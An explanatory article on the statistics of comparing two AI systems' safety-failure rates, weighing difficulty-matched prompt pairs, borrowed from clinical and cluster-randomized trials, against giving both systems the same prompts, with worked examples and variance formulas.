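# Comparing the safety-failure rates of two AI systems: does matching prompts by difficulty reduce the error?

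## What is compared, and where the error comes from

Evaluators often compare the safety of two AI systems by sending them prompts, many of them requests that a safe system should refuse, and counting the unsafe answers. A system's safety-failure rate is the share of its answers that a stated rule or judge marks as unsafe. The difference between two such rates has some error because the evaluator sees only a sample of the prompts that people might send and of the answers that the systems might give. Clinical and social trials have a similar problem, and researchers often reduce the error by matching patients, schools or villages that look alike at the outset and randomly choosing which member of each pair gets the treatment. Whether matching prompts would also reduce the error in a safety comparison depends on where that error comes from.

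### Rates, samples and standard errors

Each answer has a binary outcome, 1 if it is unsafe and 0 if it is not. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) use a second language model as a judge, which labels an answer 1 when it gives substantive help with a harmful request. The label depends on how much of the output the judge reads. Many open models print their reasoning before the final answer, and a model can write out harmful steps in the reasoning and then refuse, so Latif and colleagues report more than one rate for the same model. They also stress that a rate depends on the judge, the prompts and the model's settings.

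Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a report that accompanies the model's release, gives such rates for harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator places before the user's message), Fable 5.1 failed on 5.33% of the requests and the earlier Claude Opus 5 on 3.66%. On the company's consumer service, which uses a system prompt, Opus 5 failed more often, at 1.46% compared with 0.47% for Fable 5.1. An evaluator therefore compares whole systems, including any system prompt, and failures are usually rare.

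The prompts in a test mostly stand in for a much larger number that nobody has written down, so *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats them as a random draw from an unseen population. The failure rate in the sample estimates the rate in that population, and another draw would have given a slightly different figure. The standard error is the standard deviation of the estimate over repeated draws. For outcomes of 0 or 1, a rate r from n independent prompts has a standard error of about √(r(1 − r)/n). If a system fails on 40 of 1,000 prompts, its failure rate is 4% and the standard error is √(0.04 × 0.96/1,000), or 0.62 percentage points.

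A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, so here it runs from 2.8% to 5.2%. Intervals built this way contain the population rate in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. The method is crude when failures are few, since a system with no failures would get a standard error of zero. Latif and colleagues use the Wilson interval for single rates, which is more accurate near zero. It gives 3.0% to 5.4% for the same 40 failures, and 0 to about 0.4% for a system with no failures in 1,000 prompts.

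The formula requires independent draws. Miller shows that on a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. A safety test with twenty rewordings of one request would also violate the independence requirement.

The formula also measures error relative to the wider population of prompts, but an evaluator may have a narrower target. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accuracy on a fixed list of questions from accuracy on all similar questions. The choice of questions adds no error when the target is the fixed list. According to *New Report* (2026), a summary of that work by the American standards institute NIST, the difference between two models may be statistically significant for the list but not for the population. In *Measuring all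 the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) gives the example of a driving test with published questions, where only the list matters. Safety tests are seldom like that, because users also send prompts that are not on the list.

### Prompt variation and answer variation

A prompt's failure probability is the chance that a system's answer to it is unsafe, written p_A for system A and p_B for system B. A language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so this probability can lie between 0 and 1. For example, p_A may be close to 0 for a blunt request for a weapon and 0.3 for an ambiguous one.

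Answers can vary even when the evaluator switches this randomness off. Latif and colleagues twice gave the same 200 prompts to the same four versions of a small model, taking one answer per prompt and having the model always pick the most probable next word. In one run, a retrained version was 3 percentage points less safe than the original, with 20 unsafe answers against 14. In the other, it was 5.5 points safer. At most 1% of answers were identical across the two runs. Latif and colleagues attributed this to rounding differences in the computation, which can change one word and therefore everything after it. When they later sampled eight answers per prompt, the two versions had almost the same failure rate, 15.25% and 15.44%.

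A recorded failure therefore has two sources of variance, and the law of total variance separates them. Let Y be the outcome, 0 or 1, of one answer to one randomly drawn prompt, and let p be the system's failure probability on that prompt. Then

Var(Y) = Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)].

The first term, prompt variation, arises because failure probabilities differ from prompt to prompt. On a fixed prompt, an outcome that equals 1 with probability p has variance p(1 − p). The second term, answer variation, is the average of this variance over all prompts. Wang calls the two terms data noise and prediction noise.

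The first term is E[p²] − (E[p])² and the second is E[p] − E[p²]. When they are added, the E[p²] cancels, leaving E[p](1 − E[p]), which is the r(1 − r) in the standard error formula. So with one answer per prompt, the total depends only on the failure rate, and one cannot tell from the data how much of it comes from each term.

The split begins to matter when a system answers each prompt K times and the evaluator uses the share of unsafe answers as that prompt's score. The K answers are fresh draws with the same p, so averaging them divides the variance within the prompt by K. It does nothing to the differences between prompts:

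Var(score) = Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]/K.

The standard error of the rate is √(this variance / n), where n is the number of prompts. The table shows the standard error for three imaginary systems that each fail 4% of the time on a test of 1,000 prompts.

| How the 4% comes about | Prompt variation | Answer variation | Standard error, K = 1 | Standard error, K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt fails with probability 0.04 | 0 | 0.0384 | 0.62 points | 0.20 points |
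| A tenth of the prompts fail with probability 0.4, the rest never | 0.0144 | 0.0240 | 0.62 points | 0.41 points |
| 4% of the prompts always fail, the rest never | 0.0384 | 0 | 0.62 points | 0.62 points |

Ten answers per prompt reduce the error to a third for the system in the top row but do not reduce it for the system in the bottom row. Ten thousand prompts with one answer each would reduce the error to 0.20 points for all three systems, because n divides both terms. An evaluator who gets 10,000 answers from 1,000 prompts and treats them as independent results will report an error of 0.20 points for all three systems, and Miller warns against such pooling.

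Real systems fall between these extremes, at a point that depends on the task. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) reports that 10–34% of the variance in output came from differences among a single model's answers to the same prompt. The study used creative writing prompts and collected 100 answers to each prompt from each of 12 models. Refusing a harmful request is a different task, so those figures show only that answer variation can be too large to ignore.

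### Three ways to hand out the prompts

Suppose an evaluator can collect 2,000 answers, 1,000 from each system. In the simplest design, the evaluator draws 2,000 random prompts and randomly assigns half to A and half to B. The errors of the two rates are then independent, so their variances add. One system may get the harder half by chance. Wang compares this to two students who sat an exam in different years, where the one with the better mark may have had the easier paper.

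Matched-prompt pairing also uses 2,000 prompts, but before the comparison the evaluator gives each one a baseline difficulty score, which estimates how likely it is to produce an unsafe answer. This score could be an older model's failure rate on the prompt. The evaluator then pairs prompts with similar scores and tosses a coin for each pair to decide which prompt goes to A and which to B. This prevents either system from getting a much harder set, to the extent that the score captures what makes a prompt hard.

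In same-prompt pairing, the evaluator draws only 1,000 prompts and gives each one to both systems. The analysis uses the difference between the two systems' results on each prompt. With one answer per system, this difference is 1 if only A fails, −1 if only B fails, and 0 otherwise.

Pairing reduces the error to the extent that the two outcomes in a pair are positively correlated, because whatever raises or lowers both of them cancels out in the difference. The closest possible match is to give both systems the same prompt.

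A trial normally observes each unit under only one treatment. A patient cannot undo having taken a drug, and, as Wang remarks, people cannot completely forget what they thought before. Matching gets around this by using a second, similar patient to stand in for the first under the other treatment. An evaluator of AI systems usually doesn't need a stand-in, because both systems can answer the same prompt as many times as the budget allows, as long as each conversation starts afresh. Since the problem that made matching so useful in trials is mostly absent here, matching prompts needs a different justification.

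### A running example

Let systems A and B each give one answer to the same 1,000 prompts, with these results:

| | B fails | B does not fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fails | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| A does not fail | 5 | 955 | 960 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

System A's safety-failure rate is 4% and system B's is 2%, so the difference is 2 percentage points. Thirty prompts are discordant, meaning that exactly one of the two systems fails on each.

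Consider first an analyst who has only the two rates and treats them as if they came from separate samples. The variances add, and the standard error of the difference is

√(0.04 × 0.96/1,000 + 0.02 × 0.98/1,000) = √0.000058 ≈ 0.0076,

or about 0.76 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.5 to 3.5 points. A looks worse than B, but the gap could be slight or it could be nearly twice the estimate. Since the standard error falls only with the square root of the number of prompts, halving it would take 4,000 prompts per system in place of 1,000.

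This is expensive when people have to check the labels, or when each answer is a long piece of work by an AI agent. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) advises evaluators to balance statistical power against budget when choosing the numbers of test items and trials. A design that gives a smaller error from the same 2,000 answers is therefore useful. The calculation above discards the 15 prompts on which both systems failed, and an analysis that uses them gives a standard error of about 0.54 points.

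### Views on how to improve the comparison

One proposal is to score the prompts for difficulty in advance, pair prompts with similar scores, and randomly assign one prompt from each pair to each system. Trials in medicine and social research have long used this kind of matching. It can also be used when each request can go to only one system, such as when a company splits its live traffic between two models. How much matching reduces the error depends on how well the score predicts failure.

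Miller recommends giving both systems the same prompts and analyzing the differences in their scores. He calls the resulting reduction in error "free", since the scores of even unrelated models are likely to be positively correlated. Using the same prompts is an alternative to matching by difficulty, because a prompt that goes to both systems doesn't need to be matched with another. It is unclear how large the correlation is when systems fail on only 2% or 4% of prompts, because they may fail on largely the same ones or on quite different ones.

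With either design, an evaluator can collect several answers to each prompt. Wang argues for this using data from a very large number of model pairs. When both models get the same prompts, the remaining variation among a model's answers to one prompt is typically larger than the remaining variation across prompts, so averaging several answers can make a test much more sensitive. All of Wang's data come from tests that score correctness, in subjects such as mathematics and programming. Whether refusals behave the same way would have to be tested separately.

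Others would fix the measurement before refining the statistics. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, separates the variation that shrinks as evaluators add prompts, rewordings and repetitions from the effect of choices such as the scoring method and the temperature (how randomly a model picks its words). If an evaluator uses only one judge and one temperature, adding prompts does not average out the effect of those choices. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter, covers the more basic question of whether a score reflects the general property that the evaluator cares about. Larger tests and tighter confidence intervals reduce the error for the kind of question on the test, but they give no information about differently worded requests or conditions in actual use. On this view, reducing the standard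 error in the example from 0.76 to 0.54 points may only give the analyst a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

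## The case for matching: what trials show

Researchers have combined matching with random assignment for about a century. The earliest known trial to do so began in 1926 and tested sanocrysin, a gold compound, on patients with tuberculosis. The first in the social sciences was the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, a program to prevent delinquency among boys in Massachusetts, which the physician Richard Cabot began planning in 1935. The study's staff paired boys on 142 variables and tossed a coin within each pair to decide which boy would join the program. Matching before the coin toss makes the two groups more alike in a single study than coin tosses alone, which make them alike only on average over many hypothetical repetitions.

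Matching now matters most in cluster-randomized trials, which randomly assign whole groups of people, such as clinics or villages, to a treatment. These trials often have few groups to assign, so an unlucky draw can badly distort the result. Even there, most researchers do not use matched pairs. Imai, King and Nall (2009) counted the designs of 106 recent cluster-randomized trials in 27 leading journals for *Rejoinder*, a reply to comments on their own argument for pairing. About 19% used matched pairs, and 59% made no use of baseline information when assigning the treatment. Pairing is also rare in economists' trials, most of which are not in that count. According to Bai (2022), in *Optimality of Matched-Pair Designs in Randomized Controlled Trials*, a registry of about 5,000 economic trials lists more than 800 that used stratification, of which around 50 used matched pairs.

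### How balance removes variance

Each participant in a trial has two potential outcomes: Y(1), the result with the treatment, and Y(0), the result without it. The trial reveals only one of them. The average treatment effect is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0), and the usual estimate is the mean outcome of the treated group minus that of the control group.

Bai, Shaikh and Tabord-Meehan (2025), in *A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments*, explain the benefit of stratification using 100 participants, 40 with some characteristic and 60 without it. To add numbers to their example, suppose the 40 have a severe form of an illness and the 60 a mild form. Without treatment, 60% of severe patients and 20% of mild patients relapse. With treatment, 50% of severe patients and 10% of mild patients do. The treatment therefore lowers the relapse rate by 10 percentage points in both groups.

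If the researcher treats a random half, the treated group may get 23 severe and 27 mild patients, leaving 17 severe and 33 mild in the control group. A split at least this uneven, in either direction, happens about 30% of the time. With the 23/17 split, the expected relapse rate is 28.4% in the treated group and 33.6% in the control group, a difference of 5.2 points when the true effect is 10. Bai and colleagues call the missing 4.8 points ex-post bias, meaning the bias given the assignment that chance produced. This bias averages to zero over all possible assignments, but a researcher gets only one.

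Now suppose the researcher randomizes separately among the severe and the mild patients. Each group gets 20 severe and 30 mild patients, the expected rates are 26% and 36%, and the ex-post bias is zero.

The law of total variance, which separated prompt variation from answer variation, also applies here:

Var(estimate) = E[Var(estimate | assignment)] + Var(ex-post bias).

The first term arises because patients with the same severity still differ in whether they relapse. It is the same however the researcher draws the strata, as long as half of each stratum is treated. Only the second term depends on the design, and exact balance on severity reduces it to zero. Balancing on a characteristic therefore removes only the part of the variance that the characteristic predicts, so balancing on severity would remove none if severity had no bearing on relapse.

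### The variance of a matched-pair trial

Many characteristics, such as blood pressure or a test score, take so many values that few participants share one exactly. The researcher then pairs each participant with a close neighbor. Bai, Romano and Shaikh worked out the large-sample behavior of the estimate for pairs that match on the baseline characteristics themselves, and Bai extended the result to pairs that match on a score computed from them. With n pairs, the variance of the estimated effect is approximately

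(1/n) × { Var[Y(1)] + Var[Y(0)] − ½ Var( E[Y(1) + Y(0) | X] ) },

where X is the characteristic or score used for pairing. The first two terms in the braces give the variance of a trial that treats a random half. The last term is the gain from matching, and it depends on how much the expected sum of the two potential outcomes changes with X. This term cannot be negative, so in a large trial even a useless X does no harm.

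In the relapse example, Var[Y(1)] is 0.192 and Var[Y(0)] is 0.230. The expected value of Y(1) + Y(0) is 1.1 for severe patients and 0.3 for mild ones, so its variance across patients is 0.154. With 50 pairs, matching on severity lowers the standard error from 9.2 to 8.3 percentage points. An unmatched trial would need about 122 patients to be as precise as this matched trial of 100.

*Variance identification and efficiency analysis in randomized experiments under the matched-pair design* (Imai, 2008) shows that for a random sample of n pairs, matching lowers the variance of the estimated effect by 2/n times the covariance between the treated outcome of one member of a pair and the untreated outcome of the other. If the two outcomes have equal variances, matching multiplies the standard error by √(1 − ρ), where ρ, the matching correlation, is the correlation between these outcomes. A matching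 correlation of 0.5 cuts the standard error by 29%, one of 0.3 by 16%, and one of 0.1 by only 5%. A negative correlation would make matching increase the standard error, but this requires pairs whose members are less alike than two picked at random.

### Why pairs, and what to pair on

Strata can hold two units, or four, or forty. Bai proves that among all stratified designs that treat half of each stratum, the most precise is a matched-pair design. The researcher computes an index for each unit,

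g = E[Y(1) + Y(0) | X],

sorts the units by g, and pairs neighbors. The theorem holds at any sample size, and it does not require the treatment to have the same effect on everyone.

Matching on the sum of the potential outcomes helps, even though the trial estimates their difference, because the sum measures how much the estimate depends on which group a unit lands in. Suppose each group has n units and a coin toss decides which unit in a pair is treated. Reversing the toss moves one unit from the control group to the treated group. The control mean, which is subtracted, loses that unit's Y(0), and the treated mean gains its Y(1), so the estimate rises by (Y(0) + Y(1))/n. The other unit moves the opposite way and lowers the estimate by its own sum divided by n. The two results of the toss therefore give estimates that differ by the gap between the two sums, divided by n, and the estimates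 are the same if the sums are equal.

This can make good pairs out of units that look quite different. Suppose one patient relapses with probability 0.5 whether treated or not, and another with probability 0.9 untreated and 0.1 treated. Each patient's two probabilities sum to 1. If the first patient is treated, the expected difference is 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4, and if the second is treated, it is 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4. The true average effect for the two patients is also −0.4.

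The proof of the theorem has two steps. First, the variance that the coin tosses add to the estimate is 1/(4n²) times the sum of the squared gaps in g within pairs, and sorting by g and pairing neighbors makes this sum as small as possible. For four units with g values of 1, 2, 5 and 6, pairing neighbors gives a sum of 2, while the other two pairings give 32 and 34.

The second step deals with larger strata. Treating two of the four units at random is equivalent to choosing one of the three pairings at random and then tossing a coin in each pair, because both procedures produce the six possible assignments with equal probability. The squared gaps for the larger stratum are therefore the average over the three pairings, or about 23. Any stratum is equivalent to a random choice among pairings in this way, so its squared gaps can't be smaller than those of the best pairing.

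The theorem assumes an equal split. If the researcher can treat only a third of the units, the best strata have three members, and the index gives more weight to the treated outcome.

Nobody knows g before the trial, since it depends on the outcomes the trial is meant to measure. But pairing depends only on how g orders the units. If both potential outcomes tend to rise with a single characteristic, sorting by that characteristic gives the same pairs as sorting by g. The best characteristic is often the outcome itself, measured at baseline, such as a pupil's test score before an educational program starts. If the treatment has about the same effect on everyone, researchers can also use older data, such as the scores of last year's pupils, to predict each unit's untreated outcome, and sort by that prediction. For prompts, the equivalent would be a baseline difficulty score.

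### Gains in practice

Bai estimated how pairing participants would have affected ten published trials, all from recent issues of one economics journal. Each participant's outcome was known only with the treatment or only without it, so Bai filled in the missing outcome under three assumptions. One was that the treatment had no effect. For the other two, Bai used the outcome of a similar participant from the opposite group. Bai then simulated each design 1,000 times for every combination of trial and assumption.

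Seven of the ten trials recorded the main outcome at baseline. Pairing on that baseline outcome lowered the standard error by 10% on average, and by up to 34%, compared with the original researchers' designs. The table compares several designs with treating a random half of the sample, averaged over the trials. The mean squared error is the average squared distance between the estimate and the true effect.

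| Design | Mean squared error | Reported standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Random half treated | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random half treated, regression adjustment afterwards | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Pairs matched on the baseline outcome | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Pairs matched on all baseline characteristics | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Sets of four matched on all baseline characteristics | 0.70 | 0.83 |

In these trials, adjusting for baseline differences afterward by regression recovered little of the gain from matching. Pairing on all the characteristics gave the most accurate estimates, but the reported standard error reflected only part of the improvement. A mean squared error of 0.55 corresponds to an error about a quarter smaller, while the reported standard error fell by only 13%. With many characteristics, even the nearest neighbors are not very close, so the method for estimating the variance overstates it. Matching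 in sets of four loses some accuracy but gives shorter confidence intervals.

These figures may overstate the benefit of matching on many characteristics, because the original researchers may have picked the characteristics after seeing which ones predicted the outcome. Someone planning a new trial can't do that. Matching can also help with one outcome but not another. In a trial about job seekers, pairing them by the hours they had spent searching barely improved the estimate of the effect on the number of applications they sent.

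### The dispute over small trials

Matching has a drawback when there are few pairs. Researchers have to estimate the standard error from the data, and this estimate is unreliable when there is little data. To allow for this, they replace the 1.96 in a 95% confidence interval with a larger multiplier from the t-distribution. The multiplier grows as the degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of independent pieces of information about the variance) fall. An unmatched trial with n units in each group has 2n − 2 degrees of freedom, but a matched analysis has n − 1 because it uses only the n differences within pairs.

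The table shows the resulting multipliers. Matching multiplies the standard error by √(1 − ρ), where ρ is the matching correlation. The last column gives the ρ at which this reduction just offsets the larger multiplier.

| Pairs | Degrees of freedom, unmatched | Degrees of freedom, matched | Multiplier, unmatched | Multiplier, matched | Break-even correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 2.45 | 3.18 | 0.41 |
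| 10 | 18 | 9 | 2.10 | 2.26 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 38 | 19 | 2.02 | 2.09 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 1,998 | 999 | 1.96 | 1.96 | 0.001 |

In the 1990s several statisticians warned against pairing on these grounds. Martin and colleagues argued in 1993 that with fewer than about ten pairs, a matched trial would probably have less power (a smaller chance of detecting a real effect) than an unmatched one. *Pair-Matching vs Stratification in Cluster-Randomized Trials* (DeLong, Li and Cook, 2014), a working document for a US National Institutes of Health program, reports that Diehr and colleagues found some loss of power with three to nine pairs and recommended "breaking the matches". In this approach, the researcher assigns the treatment within pairs but analyzes the data as if there had been no pairs, which restores the degrees of freedom lost to pairing.

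Donner, Klar and colleagues replied that breaking the matches leaves the estimated treatment effect unbiased but biases the estimated effects of individual risk factors such as age. They also objected that if one cluster drops out, the researcher has to discard its partner too, and that pairing makes it hard to test whether the effect differs between clusters and to estimate how similar people within a cluster are.

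Imai, King and Nall (2009) make the most forceful case for pairing in *The Essential Role of Pair Matching in Cluster-Randomized Experiments*, where they call a failure to pair "equivalent to discarding a considerable fraction of one's data". Their main evidence is a trial of Mexico's public health insurance program, Seguro Popular. The researchers paired the catchment areas of local clinics on demographics, poverty, education and health facilities, then randomly chose one area in each pair to get the program early. They surveyed more than 32,000 households.

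For 14 outcomes measured in pesos, Imai and his coauthors calculated how much larger the variance would have been without pairing. It would have been 1.13 to 2.92 times as large when they weighted each area by the number of households surveyed, and 1.8 to 38.3 times as large when they weighted it by population. A variance 38.3 times as large means a standard error about six times as large.

Imai and colleagues also answered the argument about degrees of freedom. Martin and colleagues had assumed that all clusters are the same size, but in most real trials the sizes differ, and large clusters count for more in the average effect. If the researcher pairs clusters of similar size, the weighted outcomes within a pair are much more strongly correlated than the unweighted ones. In the Mexican data, Imai and colleagues found that this correlation was high enough to justify pairing for all but possibly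 one outcome, even with only three pairs. Two sets of commentators on the paper accepted its main recommendation.

This is a strong answer for trials of towns and clinics, but it does not help where every unit counts equally, as each prompt does in a simple failure rate. In that case, a weak match still does more harm than good when there are few pairs. The objection about dropouts is less serious than it looks because, as Bai notes, the researcher can keep one partner when the other drops out and compare the means of everyone who stayed. This gives a valid estimate for the kind of people who stay, as long as dropping out does not depend on the treatment among people with the same baseline characteristics.

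DeLong and her coauthors called for a large simulation to determine when pairing helps. Chondros, Ukoumunne and colleagues published one in 2021, in *When should matching be used in the design of cluster randomised trials?*. They generated trials with 8, 20 or 40 clusters and 5 to 100 people per cluster, and built each person's outcome from normally distributed effects for the stratum, the pair, the cluster and the individual. They set the matching correlation at 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5. For each of 1,098 combinations of settings, they simulated 2,000 trials and compared simple, stratified and matched-pair randomization by the average width of the confidence interval.

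With 10 or 20 pairs and a matching correlation of 0.3 or 0.5, the matched-pair design generally gave the narrowest intervals. At correlations of 0.05 or 0.1, matching made little or no difference. With only four pairs, simple and stratified randomization did better unless the matching correlation was 0.5. This agrees well with the break-even correlations in the table above. Breaking the matches in the analysis recovered the lost precision when there were few pairs and the match was weak. At correlations of 0.3 or 0.5, it made the intervals wider than necessary because it discarded the precision gained by matching.

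Chondros and colleagues add that researchers tend to be too optimistic about their matches, and that they seldom know the matching correlation in advance. There is also a ceiling on it. Matching can cancel differences between clusters but not the chance differences among the people sampled from each one. With n people per cluster and a correlation r between people in the same cluster, the matching correlation can't exceed

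nr / (1 + (n − 1)r).

If r is 0.05, the ceiling is 0.21 with 5 people per cluster and 0.84 with 100. Choosing different baseline variables can't raise this ceiling, but measuring more people per cluster can, much as collecting repeated answers to each prompt would. The simulation used normally distributed outcomes. Chondros and colleagues advise care in applying it to sparse outcomes, and unsafe answers are usually sparse.

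### Estimating the variance with one treated unit per pair

In a review that DeLong and her coauthors cite, the economist Guido Imbens agreed that pairs are the most precise design but still recommended many small strata of more than two units, because the variance is hard to estimate from pairs. In a stratum with several treated and several control units, the researcher can estimate the variance from how much units under the same treatment differ. A pair has only one treated unit and one control unit, so the researcher can't make that comparison, and the data from one pair can't separate the effect of the treatment from chance.

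The traditional solution, the paired t-test, calculates the difference within each pair and measures how much these differences vary between pairs. It works if the treatment has the same average effect in every pair. If the effect differs, the spread reflects real differences between pairs as well as chance, and the estimated variance is usually too large. Imai shows that the variance estimate is still unbiased if the pairs are themselves a random sample from a population of pairs. But researchers normally sample individual units and pair them afterwards. Bai notes that in this case a test meant to reject a true hypothesis 5% of the time might do so only 1% of the time. In the ten economic trials, the problem was very mild for pairs matched on the baseline outcome, because effects did not differ much among participants.

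Comparing neighboring pairs gives a better estimate. The only difficult part of the variance formula is Var(E[Y(1) + Y(0) | X]), the variance of the index g, which equals the mean of g² minus the square of the mean of g. The mean of g is easy to estimate because it is the sum of the two group means. The mean of g² is harder.Squaring the sum of the two outcomes in each pair and averaging over pairs gives an estimate that is too high, because each sum is g plus noise, and squaring the noise adds an upward bias.

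Suppose every patient relapses with probability 0.5, with or without treatment, so g is 1 for everyone. The number of relapses in a pair is 0, 1 or 2, with probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼. The average square is 1.5, although g² is 1. If we instead multiply the totals of two neighboring pairs, the average product is 1 × 1 = 1, which equals g², because chance affects the two pairs independently. When the pairs are sorted by X, neighbors have nearly the same g, so averaging these products over the trial gives a good estimate of the mean of g². Bai and colleagues trace the idea to survey statisticians of the 1950s, who merged neighboring strata for the same reason. They present it as an answer to the view, which they associate with Klar and Donner, that variance estimation is a basic limitation of matched pairs.

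*A New Design-Based Variance Estimator for Finely Stratified Experiments* (Bai, Romano and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar method for when the researcher cares only about the units in the trial, as an evaluator might care only about a fixed list of questions. With an even number n of pairs, the researcher groups neighboring pairs in twos, squares the difference between the two estimated effects in each group, adds up the squares, and divides by n². If two neighboring pairs have the same true effect, it cancels in the subtraction and only chance remains. The traditional method compares each pair with the overall average, so it counts every real difference in effect as noise.

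The improvement can be large. In one simulation with 100 units, the effect of the treatment changed steeply with the baseline characteristic. When pairs contained close neighbors, the average length of the 95% confidence intervals was 1.96 with the traditional method and 0.79 with the new one. Both methods' intervals covered the true effect more than 95% of the time. Bai and his coauthors then made the matches poor on purpose, pairing the unit with the lowest baseline value with the highest, the second lowest with the second highest, and so on. The intervals grew to about 4.6 or 4.7 under both methods, and the new method's advantage almost disappeared.

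## The case for giving both systems the same prompts

Two prompts with the same difficulty score can still differ in topic, wording or the kind of harm they ask for. If both systems answer the same prompt, every feature of it that affects the chance of failure is the same for both, including features nobody has thought to measure. Giving every prompt to both systems also removes the risk that random assignment gives one of them a harder set.

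The now standard advice to give both language models the same prompts comes from Miller's November 2024 paper, but the statistics behind it are much older.

### The variance of the difference

Suppose systems A and B answer the same n prompts, with A giving K_A answers to each prompt and B giving K_B. For each prompt, let d be the share of A's answers that are unsafe minus the same share for B. The estimated difference between the two failure rates is the average of d over the prompts.

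The law of total variance splits the variance of d into two parts. The expected value of d on a prompt is p_A − p_B, and this varies from prompt to prompt with variance Var(p_A − p_B). On a fixed prompt, A's share has variance p_A(1 − p_A)/K_A and B's share has variance p_B(1 − p_B)/K_B. These two variances add, because one system's random choice of words has no effect on the other's. The variance of the estimated difference is therefore

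{ Var(p_A − p_B) + E[p_A(1 − p_A)]/K_A + E[p_B(1 − p_B)]/K_B } / n.

If each system had its own random sample of n prompts, the first term would be Var(p_A) + Var(p_B). The other two terms would be the same. Since

Var(p_A − p_B) = Var(p_A) + Var(p_B) − 2Cov(p_A, p_B),

using the same prompts lowers the variance by 2Cov(p_A, p_B)/n. The covariance is positive when the prompts that are risky for one system tend to be risky for the other. Pairing removes only prompt variation that the two systems share. It does nothing about answer variation.

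*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (2026) proves the same result for systems that people score by hand. But using the same items for both systems helped less when people scored only some of the answers and an automatic metric helped with the rest, because the metric usually tracked each system's human scores better than it tracked the difference between the two systems' scores.

### How much the running example gains

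In the running example, d is 1 on the 25 prompts where only A fails, −1 on the 5 where only B fails, and 0 on the other 970. Its average is 0.02 and the average of d² is 0.03, so its variance is 0.03 − 0.02² = 0.0296. The standard error is √(0.0296/1,000), or 0.54 percentage points, compared with 0.76 points when the two rates were treated as separate samples. The 95% confidence interval narrows from 0.5–3.5 to 0.9–3.1 points. With separate samples, each system would need about 1,960 prompts to get the same precision.

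Pairing reduces the variance only because the two systems' failures covary. Both systems fail on 1.5% of the prompts, but if their failures were independent, both would fail on only 0.04 × 0.02 = 0.08%. The covariance is the difference, 0.015 − 0.0008 = 0.0142. Pairing lowers the variance by twice the covariance, or 0.0284, from 0.058 to 0.0296.

If the two systems' failures have negative covariance, pairing increases the standard error, but only slightly when failures are rare. If A and B never failed on the same prompt, the standard error would be 0.77 points, compared with 0.76 without pairing. If B failed only on prompts where A also failed, it would be 0.44 points. When failures are rare, using the same prompts may therefore reduce the error far more than it could increase it, although how much real systems' unsafe answers overlap has to be measured.

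Matched-prompt pairing can, in principle, do better than giving both systems the same prompts. It uses 2,000 different prompts to get the same 2,000 answers, and a larger sample of prompts represents the population better. For n pairs matched on a score X, Bai's formula for matched trials gives a variance reduction of ½Var(E[p_A + p_B | X])/n, compared with 2Cov(p_A, p_B)/n for the same prompts. If the score predicted both failure probabilities perfectly, matching would do at least as well as using the same prompts. A realistic score misses part of what makes a prompt hard. Suppose it captured half of the covariance in the running example, with A's expected failure probability twice B's at every level of the score. The standard error would then be about 0.65 points, compared with 0.76 for unmatched prompts and 0.54 for the same prompts, which require no score.

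The gain also depends on both systems failing and succeeding often enough for their results to vary together. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this for 44 image classifiers in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*. Each pair was one classifier's results on a clean image and a degraded version of it, rather than two systems' results on the same input. The table shows the variance of the paired difference as a fraction of the unpaired variance.

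| How the image was degraded | Paired variance / unpaired variance | Reduction in standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Digital corruption | 0.32 | 43% |
| Photographed from a screen | 0.55 | 26% |
| Printed and photographed | 0.87 | 7% |
| Printed and photographed in extreme conditions | 0.98 | 1% |

In the extreme conditions the classifiers got nearly everything wrong, so their results had little variation for pairing to cancel. A safety test can have the same problem when failures are rare. If system B never fails, its results do not vary, so the paired and unpaired standard errors are the same.

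### Sorting the pairs changes nothing

An evaluator who has already given both systems the same prompts might still want to use a baseline difficulty score, by sorting the results or by comparing the systems within groups of similar prompts. Neither changes the estimated difference. The estimate is (1/n)Σd, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. For groups, let group s contain n_s prompts with an average difference of D_s. Weighting each group by its share of the prompts gives

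Σ_s (n_s/n) × D_s = Σ_s (n_s/n) × (1/n_s) × (sum of d in group s) = (1/n)Σd.

Splitting the prompts by difficulty and weighting each group by its size leaves the overall difference unchanged, because the group sizes cancel. Suppose 200 prompts in the running example are hard and 800 are easy, and that 20 of the 25 A-only failures and 3 of the 5 B-only failures are on hard prompts. The difference is 17/200, or 8.5 points, on the hard prompts and 3/800, or 0.375 points, on the easy ones. The weighted average is 0.2 × 8.5 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 2 points, as before. The breakdown may be interesting, but it doesn't make the overall estimate more accurate. A difficulty score can do that only if it affects which prompts enter the test or brings in outside information about how common each kind of prompt is.

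Grouping similar prompts is also a poor substitute for giving both systems the same prompts. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six small language models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects. A regression that accounted only for each question's subject gave a standard error of 1.57 percentage points for the difference between two models, close to the unpaired figure. Accounting for the individual question as well lowered it to 1.30 points.

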